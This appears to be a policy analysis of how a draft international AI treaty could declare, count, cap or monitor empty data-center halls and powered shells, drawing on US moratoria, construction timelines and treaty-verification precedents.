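Duties under the draft begin when a group of chips passes 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days of the treaty taking force, each government would have to find every such cluster on its territory, house it in a declared facility, and send a register to a new Coalition Technical Body. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and governments would update it every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve the move.

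The other members would first learn of an empty hall from the notice of a chip transfer to it, and only if the chips were on the register.

Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" broadly enough to include power supplies and cooling equipment, which a fitted-out hall already has. But they use the term only in provisions for shutting hardware down or punishing violations. If inspectors can't establish what a facility is being used for, its owner has to switch the hardware off. A government that breaks the treaty may have to give up hardware, and as a last resort other members may destroy it by military force. A fitted-out hall could therefore be subject to these measures without ever having been declared.

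The treaty would also create empty halls. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, and bigger ones in buildings that inspectors cannot secure, would have to move into larger monitored facilities. The vacated rooms would still have working power and cooling, but they would drop off the register as soon as the last chips left.

Before any limits apply, the plan would have the United States and China exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers that run them. This is the closest the plan comes to a site declaration. The two governments could easily add empty sites to these disclosures, but yearly reporting is too slow for such sites because an owner can fit out a shell in less than a year.

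In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart discuss requiring governments to report every data center above about 5 MW. They object that the list would include classified government sites and hundreds or thousands of entries, most of them buildings without AI chips. They still conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring data-center construction as well as chips.

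Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat a data center as a possible violation in itself. If an agreement restricted the size, number and location of large computing facilities, inspectors would need to detect the construction of a prohibited one as well as its operation. Most of the paper's ten methods rely on detecting chips, heat or electricity use, and an empty site has almost none of these.

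One verification goal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to show that nobody has a hidden AI data center or a large scattered collection of chips. It is unclear whether a hall without chips would count as a hidden AI data center. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so that rules have to cover small data centers too. They also point out that governments can track each other's investment in power infrastructure without cooperation, which would help them check a list of declared sites.

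### What a declaration would add

A new shell takes about 10 months to build and another 4 to 10 months to fit out. If the owner had to declare the site within 30 days of starting the foundations, the other members would have 13 to 19 months' warning before it was ready to run.

Members would have far less time if a party converted an existing building. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had its first 25,000 H100-equivalents in place in Memphis 109 days after work began, so a report on day 30 would have come 79 days earlier. That is still much longer than 14 days, and long enough for members to ask questions and send inspectors.

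Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs data for chip imports far beyond what a country's declared facilities need. That check works only if inspectors know how much room the facilities have. If a country imports 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year and has declared 500 MW of empty halls, inspectors know where to look for the chips and can count them. If it has declared no empty halls, it has to explain where the chips went. A dishonest government could declare halls it never meant to fill to explain its imports, so inspectors would have to confirm that the chips arrived.

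Early notice would also make inspection cheaper. Scher and colleagues expect existing data centers to be retrofitted with cameras and tamper-proof equipment, and the chips to be moved out of any building where this is impossible. They note that the IAEA publishes design guidelines that make nuclear plants easier to inspect. A developer who hears from inspectors while the foundations are being laid can leave room for their meters and cameras.

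A register would also be useful when a member leaves the agreement. Finke would tie the notice period for withdrawal to construction time, which members can't estimate without knowing which halls already exist. The draft treaty sets the period at 12 months. The departing government would have to hand over or disable its chips and other "ASI-enabling assets" (those that could help build artificial superintelligence). The treaty gives chip-making equipment as an example, and it is unclear whether an empty hall would count.

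Requiring prepared sites to be declared would create a breach that is easy to prove. Suppose satellite images show a 100 MW hall with cooling installed but no heat. Under the draft treaty, its owner has broken no rule. Another member could raise a concern, and the host government would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, but it could truthfully answer that the hall has no chips. An inspection would need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site.

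If owners had to declare empty halls, failing to declare one would be a violation whatever the hall was for. Such a rule would avoid most of the kind of argument that arose under SALT I, when the United States and the Soviet Union spent about four years disputing the purpose of some new silos. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to nuclear practice, in which inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and suggests that an agreement could also make the refusal itself a procedural violation. A missing declaration could be treated the same way.

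Requiring declaration would also give insiders something definite to report. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, who reveal undeclared data centers. An electrician who can't tell what chips a hall will hold can still report where it is, and the Technical Body can check whether it is on the register.

Some owners, especially small developers, would omit sites by mistake. The agreement could give an owner 30 days after the first inquiry to correct the record. A government hiding a site could use the same grace period, but only by declaring the site. The deadline should be in the treaty text, since the IAEA's long dispute with Iran over early notice concerned a rule in a side arrangement.

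### A possible rule

The rule below would apply to sites with at least 10 MW of planned power, counting both grid supply and on-site generation.

| Stage | Event that triggers a report | Who reports | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land held | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Permits and grid power secured | A utility signs a contract with a delivery date | The utility, in a yearly list | Site, megawatts, delivery date |
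| Powered shell | Crews start on the foundations, a dedicated substation or the conversion of an existing building | The owner, within 30 days | Location, planned power and its sources, floor area, whether there is a tenant |
| Fitted-out hall without chips | The owner orders cooling equipment or switchgear, and later finishes the hall | The owner, within 14 days each time | Cooling capacity, IT power, completion date |
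| Running cluster | Chips are due to arrive | The government, under the chip rules | Chip types, quantities, serial numbers |

Owners would report physical facts and would not have to state a purpose, because many developers start building before they know who the tenant will be. Owners would confirm each entry every 90 days, on the same schedule as the chip register.

The 10 MW threshold is a compromise. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that about 540 working data centers exceeded that size, which suggests a manageable list, and outsiders have shown they can find running facilities down to roughly 10 MW. A 100 MW threshold would cut the list to about 140 but miss most sites that could exceed a low training limit. A 5 MW threshold would catch more of the small clusters that a party might link for distributed training, but inspectors would have trouble finding any that owners left out.

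A party could still evade the rule with many small sites. Twenty shells of 9 MW each would have about 138 MW of IT power in total, enough for 138,000 H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each. Those chips could finish a 5×10^26 FLOP run in under five months, even at the lower utilization of a run split across sites. The threshold would also have to fall as chips become more energy-efficient. At the current rate of improvement, the computing capacity that needs 10 MW today will need about 4 MW in three years.

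An owner might also divide one campus into several smaller ones on paper. Scher and colleagues would bar governments from splitting up chip clusters to stay below their threshold, and a rule on sites would need a similar ban on splitting up power capacity.

National authorities would collect the reports from owners and utilities and pass them to the Technical Body. The United States has a similar system for chemical weapons, in which a 1998 law and Commerce Department regulations bind private companies. The Technical Body could then check the reports by comparing them with satellite images and utility contracts and by visiting sites.

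New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. At that rate, visiting each of 540 sites once would take 30 years. The IAEA is a better model because it monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Most shells would need only two visits, one when the roof is on and one when the hall is finished.

Finished halls need closer attention because chips can be installed in them quickly. In the three weeks to 2 September 2024, xAI's first Memphis cluster grew from 25,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3,400 a day. At that pace, a party could install about 300,000 in the 90 days between two updates. But an empty hall draws almost no power, so a sealed meter on its supply would show when someone started running chips there. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place.

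### Two test cases

Suppose a developer in Ohio starts work on a 60 MW shell in March 2027, with a utility contract but no tenant. The site first appears on the utility's yearly list, and the developer declares it by April. The roof goes on in January 2028, and an inspector visits. The building stands empty until July, when a cloud company leases it and orders cooling equipment. The developer reports the order within two weeks. Fit-out finishes between November 2028 and May 2029.

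Under the draft treaty alone, the other members would first hear of this building two weeks before AI chips were due, and would never hear of it if the tenant installed ordinary servers. Under the rule, they would hear at least a year and a half earlier, whatever the tenant installed. If the tenant installed ordinary servers, an inspector would confirm it once, and the owner would then only have to renew the entry.

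The declaration would not show what the developer intended, because a ministry that ordered a shell through a front company would file the same report as a commercial developer. But vacant space is so scarce in North America that a group of finished American shells left without tenants for two years would stand out in the register. The same pattern would mean less in China, where partly empty halls appear to be common.

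Suppose the developer wants to build one 300 MW project and asks three utilities for power. Nobody reports the requests, because no utility has agreed to supply the project. If one utility signs a contract, the site goes on its next yearly list, and the developer drops the other two requests. The site could be listed up to a year after the contract is signed, which is tolerable because a site at this stage needs another 15 to 24 months to be ready, even with chips in storage.

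Counting requests would make the register close to useless. It would show 900 MW for this developer and 474 GW for Texas in August 2026, very little of it reserved. Another government could mistake such a total for preparation to break out of the agreement, and a party with a real secret project could hide it among hundreds of imaginary ones. Signed contracts have the same problem to a lesser degree, so entries should lapse if the delivery date passes without construction.

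If requests need not be declared, a state that owns both the utility and the developer could reserve power for a site without signing anything. The other members would then learn of the site only when crews started work on the substation or the foundations.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that an agreement should track chips instead. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, and that inspectors who visit a data center will look for chips anyway. If tracking were complete, a register of empty sites would add little, since a prohibited run could use the chips already in declared halls. But Koopmanschap and Barten judge that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. Even if most of those are in ordinary data centers, a party that kept some back would need somewhere to run them, and inspectors would be more likely to find the place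 if they knew which halls had room.

Owners of ordinary data centers would do most of the paperwork. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80 percent of data-center power went to uses other than AI, and although AI's share has almost certainly grown, many of the declared buildings would never hold an AI chip. But each owner would answer only about ten questions. The Texas audit had more than 250, and nearly all the audited projects responded.

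Developers in Texas also guard their plans so closely that hardly any were willing to let ERCOT publish their answers. A confidential register would partly address this concern, and developers could still bank land without telling anyone. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, and the draft treaty has similar confidentiality rules.

Those rules protect developers less than they seem to, because the Technical Body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A developer in Germany or the UAE would be disclosing its plans to two governments whose companies compete with it. The register could instead be limited to location, power, dates and stage, with tenants' names left with the national authority. Inspectors could read the building plans on site. Scher and colleagues already propose on-site review for training data, with supervised access,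 a log of who looked at what, and a ban on removing storage devices.

An adversary could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Iran's military threatened OpenAI's data center in the UAE during the 2026 war, and the draft treaty allows attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. The list would reveal little about running data centers, since intelligence services can probably already locate those above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would reveal more about empty shells, which outsiders find hard to identify. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of risk when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under a classified agreement attached to the 1991 START treaty.

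Classified sites are a harder case. Harack and colleagues consider the conflict between transparency and security the central political problem for some AI agreements. The draft treaty would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities. An inspector would also learn less from a hall without computers, although its layout might be secret.

Exempting military sites altogether would leave a large gap. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 US naval reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a military project might not need the grid. A government could instead declare the location and power of a classified hall but keep inspectors out of the building. A sealed meter on the power supply would show whether the hall was still empty.

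## Should empty capacity count toward a limit, or be capped?

An agreement should probably not count powered shells toward a party's computing power limit or cap them. A 100 MW shell could count as 20,000 to 106,000 H100-equivalents, depending on choices that the parties would have to negotiate. A cap tight enough to lengthen breakout time would also stop much ordinary construction in the United States. A limit on large fitted-out halls that stand empty without monitoring is easier to defend.

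Under a counting rule, each party has an allowance of computing power, and an empty hall uses up part of it, though it counts for less than one with chips. A party could then keep more empty halls by holding fewer chips. A cap limits a party's empty capacity, in megawatts, regardless of what chips it owns.

No published draft seems to count empty capacity toward a limit or cap it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would limit chip production and five would monitor electricity use, but none would limit buildings or power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs, not a country's total stock of chips, so it has no national allowance that an empty hall could count against. The examples below assume an illustrative allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents.

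### Counting one shell

A shell that can supply 100 MW of IT power would hold about 77,000 H100 chips at the power use of xAI's first Memphis cluster, which ran about 100,000 of them on 130 MW. By December 2025 OpenAI's Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips on just over 200 MW, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the same shell would hold about 125,000 H100-equivalents. That is an increase of more than 60 percent from one chip generation, with no change to the building. With Huawei's chips, at the power use Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, the shell would hold only 48,000.

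Negotiators would therefore have to agree on which chips to assume. If every hall counted as though it held the best chips on sale, a Chinese hall would use up 2.6 times as much allowance as it would if counted with Huawei's chips. If each party's own chips set the rate, an American hall would use up 2.6 times as much as a Chinese hall with the same power, and Washington, rather than Beijing, would object. The rate would also have to be revised regularly. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, the shell will hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents in three years.

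Measuring power at the utility connection instead of at the computers would cut all these figures by about a quarter, since part of the supply goes to cooling and losses.

The discount is harder to settle. One method weights each stage of site readiness by the share of total building time it saves. Another compares the months a site still needs to become a running cluster with the warning that other members need. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, so a site's weight would be 1 − (months left ÷ 12), or zero if it needs more than 12 months.

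| Stage | Months left, with chips in hand | Share of building time saved, on-site power | Share saved, new grid connection | Weight against a 12-month warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land held | 18–36 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permits and grid power secured | 15–24 | 0.17–0.33 | 0.50–0.69 | 0 |
| Powered shell | 4–10 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.79–0.92 | 0.17–0.67 |
| Fitted-out hall without chips | 1–2 | 0.94 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.83–0.92 |
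| Running cluster | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The warning-based weight better reflects what the other members care about, because it ignores time savings that still leave them enough time to respond. But the weight depends on how much time they think they need. With a 24-month warning period, the midpoint for a shell rises from 0.42 to 0.71, and a site with only permits and power begins to count.

The next table applies the midpoint of each range to the 100 MW shell.

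| Chips assumed | Undiscounted | Time saved, on-site power (0.75) | Time saved, grid (0.85) | 12-month warning (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 77,000 | 58,000 | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| GB200 | 125,000 | 94,000 | 106,000 | 52,000 |
| Huawei, at Horinger's power use | 48,000 | 36,000 | 41,000 | 20,000 |

The shell would use between 2 and 11 percent of the illustrative allowance, and nothing about the building says which figure is right.

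All these weights assume the owner has chips ready. If the owner needs two years to get them and has on-site power, a shell saves at most 10 months, so its weight falls to between zero and about 0.25.

Counting both halls and chips also counts some capacity twice. Suppose a party has declared 125,000 H100-equivalents in storage and owns the 100 MW shell. If the shell is counted as though it held GB200 chips, with a weight of 0.75, the party's total comes to 219,000, but it can run only 125,000. The declared chips already count in full, so the hall adds a risk only if the party has other chips that it has not declared. If the other members put the chance of that at one in ten, the shell should count for about 9,000, which would be added to the party's total even if it had hidden nothing. New START had a better reason to count empty launchers, because it set no limit on stored missiles.

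### Counting one project three times

If the agreement gave every request the weight of a site with secured power, about 0.25, a 300 MW project filed with three utilities would use up about 281,000 H100-equivalents of the allowance at GB200 density, compared with 94,000 if it were counted once. The two duplicate requests would use up more of the allowance than the 100 MW shell would if counted at its full capacity.

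Across a whole grid, the error would outweigh everything else. The 474 GW of requests in Texas in August 2026 would come to about 114 million H100-equivalents after allowing for cooling and losses, five times what NVIDIA is expected to ship in 2026.

Giving grid requests a weight of zero prevents most double counting, and counting only signed contracts prevents more. A developer could still sign with two utilities and cancel one contract later, but deposits make that expensive. Whoever keeps the count would need to assign each project one identifier across all utilities.

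### What a cap would have to look like

A cap avoids the problem of converting megawatts into computing capacity, because inspectors can count megawatts without assuming which chips would be installed. Data-center halls are also easier to track than chips, which a truck can carry out of a warehouse overnight. A 100 MW hall stays in place and has a signed agreement for its utility connection.

For a party with 100,000 H100-equivalents in storage, a cap that left it with only permits and power instead of a shell would add 11 to 14 months to its breakout time.

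If an agreement collapsed, a cap could also slow the race that followed by preventing one side from holding 10 GW of spare shells, which could give it a lead of about 11 months.

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly let the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, so that members could replace ageing chips and expand modestly but could not build up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. Applied to data centers, the same reasoning would allow replacement halls and some growth but forbid a reserve.

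It is difficult to choose the size of a cap. About 80 MW of halls could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents of GB200 chips, so a cap meant to keep a training run of that size out of spare buildings would have to be lower than that. The unlet space in CBRE's eight main North American markets is already 148 MW. A looser cap might aim only to prevent a run on the scale that Epoch AI projects for late 2027, which would need about 1.5 GW.

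Even that is less than ordinary construction requires. The United States completes about 11 GW of data centers a year, and each takes roughly 4 to 10 months to fit out. Some 4 to 9 GW must therefore be without computers at any moment, even if every building has a tenant and chips on order. A cap of 10 GW would not restrict this construction, but 10 GW is also the amount of empty capacity that gives its owner the 11-month lead.

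Drafters could exempt buildings that have a tenant or a chip order, but a government that wanted a reserve could then get around the cap by having a friendly company sign the leases.

### Moratoria on data-center building

In practice, the nearest thing to a cap is a moratorium. Local and state governments across the United States have proposed or adopted hundreds of them in the past two years, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying a report by Datacenter Dynamics. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, though officials in other states were hesitant to follow New York's lead.

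Local governments mostly want time to write rules. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says that a moratorium may suspend zoning approvals, water and sewer service or, less often, electrical service. It predicts that courts will strike down permanent bans as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use, so most places choose a pause. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban anyway in September 2026, according to the newsletter Strisker, and eight more jurisdictions approved moratoria that week.

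Several of these pauses affect places that matter to the industry:

- Loudoun County, Virginia, which has 245 data centers operating or under construction, stopped taking applications for 12 months. The pause covers substations as well as data centers, although the industry supplies about 40 percent of the county's revenue.
- Memphis, home of xAI's Colossus sites, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).
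- Aurora, Colorado, paused applications in much of the city until September 2027 after residents complained about water, the power grid and industry near their homes, as OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* reports.
- Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause over utility costs, the environment and grid reliability, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

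States have begun to act too. Besides the Texas pause on grid connections, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, and a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. In New Mexico, governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day. Legislators there are discussing an 18-month moratorium, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that they are concerned about electricity prices and water.

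None of these state and local measures appears to have been intended to slow AI training, but unease about AI may be helping them pass. In a CBS News exit poll at the 2026 midterm elections, most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data center in their community.

The main exception is a federal bill for a national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, lists its aims as protecting workers, consumers and the environment, but the sponsors also present it as a way to slow AI itself. Sanders said so directly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026), and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*,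 adds that the bill would stop a global race.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines which buildings are for AI, so its text is useful to anyone drafting a cap. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also qualifies if it exceeds 20 MW and its design provides either 20 kilowatts to a single rack or liquid cooling to the hardware. Because this second test depends on design, it can cover a building before any chips arrive.

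The bill would bar building or upgrading such sites, including projects under way, until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers, and expressly ended the moratorium. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. A separate section would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

But a plain shell, designed without cooling or rack power, would probably fall outside the definition. A developer could finish the building and would have to stop only at the fit-out. When the moratorium ended, the owner would be 4 to 10 months from a running cluster. Meanwhile, American chip factories and their suppliers would have fewer places to send their products, so the country could end the pause with both empty shells and stored chips.

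Critics disagree about whether the bill would slow AI at all. Donald Kimball argues in a Tucson newspaper that it would not, because AI also depends on chips, models and networks that improve together. That seems too strong for the United States, where powered buildings have recently been the scarcer input and a halt to new ones would soon have an effect. But he has a point about chips, since replacing H100s with GB200s in a full hall would add about 60 percent to its computing power on the same electricity supply. The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether it would prevent this.

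Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that Sanders's public statement leads with the environment and electricity costs and mentions AI safety last. The bill's findings, however, consist mostly of warnings about AI from industry leaders and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

### The case against a cap

Asterisk makes a stronger objection to the bill's definition. High-density racks also appear in business and cloud data centers, and AI accounted for only about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025. An international cap that used a similar test would restrict much computing that no member wants to stop. Much of the rest would run existing models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow.

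A cap would also not cover substitutes for a shell, such as converted factories with gas turbines. It would therefore constrain commercial developers who follow the rules more than a government with a suitable factory.

Chip controls might make a cap redundant. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that members could track every new chip because so few companies make the critical components, and could halt production at any factory they could not monitor. If that worked, the only chips outside the system would be ones made before the agreement. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are typically useful for a few years, so these older chips would become less of a threat over time and denying them somewhere to run would matter less, which is a reason to give any cap an expiry date.

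But if tracking worked badly, a cap could make the problem worse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips may increasingly sit in warehouses when companies order them on fixed schedules and power arrives late. A cap on halls without a matching limit on chip production would have the same result. Members would then have more uninstalled chips to guard, and prepared sites shorten a breakout most when there are many such chips.

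Announcing a cap in advance could start a building rush. Aurora's council voted down a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October before adopting its pause on 23 November, so developers had months of warning. Hours before the pause took effect, Microsoft applied to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet. Microsoft may have planned to file that week anyway, but the timing shows how developers can beat a deadline. Loudoun County guarded against this by backdating its moratorium to 15 September. An international agreement could do the same, since archived satellite images would show which sites had broken ground by the cut-off date. Governments could still rush to build before talks became public.

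### Moving chips into monitored halls

An agreement that consolidates chips would need spare halls, according to the notes to Article V of the draft treaty. Under the draft, members should also avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, which would take still more space, although Scher and colleagues do not consider this separation essential.

If inspectors had to move 500,000 H100s out of small server rooms, the chips would need 650 MW of halls at Colossus 1's power use per chip, more than four times the space available in CBRE's eight markets. A fit-out usually takes longer than the 120 days the draft treaty allows for consolidation, so the halls would have to be finished before the treaty took effect. A cap on empty halls that began the day the treaty took effect would forbid the space needed for consolidation.

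The conflict is manageable if the cap exempts declared consolidation halls or starts after consolidation. Scher and colleagues suggest consolidating in stages, beginning with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and continuing with smaller ones. Small clusters are the most likely to need new space, so the exemption would have to last until consolidation ends.

A cap on empty halls would also leave out some of the quickest routes to a breakout. It would not cover a hall full of chips switched off on inspectors' orders, which the owner could restart much faster than anyone could fill an empty hall.

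### A power-rich state and a chip-rich state

The same cap would affect two countries very differently. The example below compares a state that has many halls but few spare chips with one that has many spare chips but few halls. It assumes a cap of 1 GW and GB200 density, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents per GW.

| | Power-rich state | Chip-rich state |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fitted-out halls | 5 GW | 0.5 GW |
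| Spare chips, H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 4 million |
| Extra computing it could run now | 500,000 | 625,000 |
| Halls it must give up | 4 GW | None |
| Extra computing it could run now, under the cap | 500,000 | 625,000 |
| If the power-rich state imports 4 million chips, or the chip-rich one builds 3 GW: without the cap | 4.5 million | 4 million |
| The same, with the cap | 1.25 million | 1.25 million |

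On the first day, the cap does not change what either state could run. But the power-rich state gives up 4 GW of halls, whose shells alone would have cost $16–32 billion at Netzer's prices, before fit-out. It could avoid this loss by filling the halls with ordinary servers, which would put it a month or two further from a breakout than before. The chip-rich state gives up nothing yet, but it could no longer build space to house its chips.

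Without a cap, a state with empty halls could expand faster than one that still has to build them. Imported chips can arrive within weeks if export controls loosen, whereas 3 GW of halls takes a year or more to build. Members who worry about sudden changes would therefore care more about the power-rich state's empty halls. China is closer to being the power-rich state today and the United States is closer to the other position, but either could switch within a few years, so neither government could be sure which side of the rule it would end up on.

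A cap would also put slow builders at a disadvantage. If the United States and Germany both held shells when an agreement ended, they could bring them into operation in about the same time. If a cap had removed the shells, Germany would be 18 months behind, judging by the building times in the Carnegie model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground on authoritarian rivals in the AI buildout, so they recommend faster permits and grid connections. They do not discuss a cap, but one that froze construction everywhere would also preserve these differences in speed.

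### Narrower rules

A limit on fitted-out halls alone would avoid most of these drawbacks. Developers could keep building shells, which are cheap and useful for many purposes, but would not install cooling and electrical equipment until they had approved chips or ordinary servers to put in. A party that stopped at the shell would be 3 to 8 months further from a running cluster than one with a fitted-out hall. It could shorten that delay by storing the equipment beside the building, so the limit would also have to cover large stocks of switchgear and chillers. Such stocks are harder to judge than a finished hall because the equipment has many other buyers.

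The limit would also need an exception for halls awaiting a scheduled delivery. Most commercial halls fill within a month or two, so an owner might have 90 days to fill a hall after finishing it. If it were still empty after that, the owner could install ordinary computers, accept monitoring or remove the cooling.

The agreement could also impose a waiting period, forbidding owners to install cooling equipment or switchgear for, say, 90 days after they report ordering it. A party intent on breaking out would ignore the wait, but that would be a plain violation that inspectors could see months before the first training run. Commercial builders would lose little time if they gave notice early, since they have to wait longer than that for switchgear anyway.

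With **monitored empty halls**, inspectors would seal the doors and meter the power supply, so they would learn within days if someone began installing chips. Monitoring would not directly lengthen breakout, which would still take 6 to 8 months with 100,000 chips ready. That is probably enough time for other members to respond if they agree quickly, but not if they have to spend most of it arguing about what the meter shows. This option suits consolidation halls best, because the inspectors would already be there.

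Scher and colleagues suggest a stricter version for clusters already in use, in which members put key AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize or destroy it if a member withdrew. Members could put spare halls there too. A government would find it easier to give up control of an empty building than of its chips. The host would need enough power, though, and both sides would have to trust its neutrality.

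Delaying grid power is the easiest measure to administer. A utility could finish the line to a shell and leave the breaker open until the owner showed which computers would be installed. This would restrain companies that depend on the grid, as the Texas pause has shown. It would do little to restrain a government that had decided to break the agreement, because that government could order the utility to close the breaker. An inspector's seal on the breaker would at least let the other members find out if this happened.
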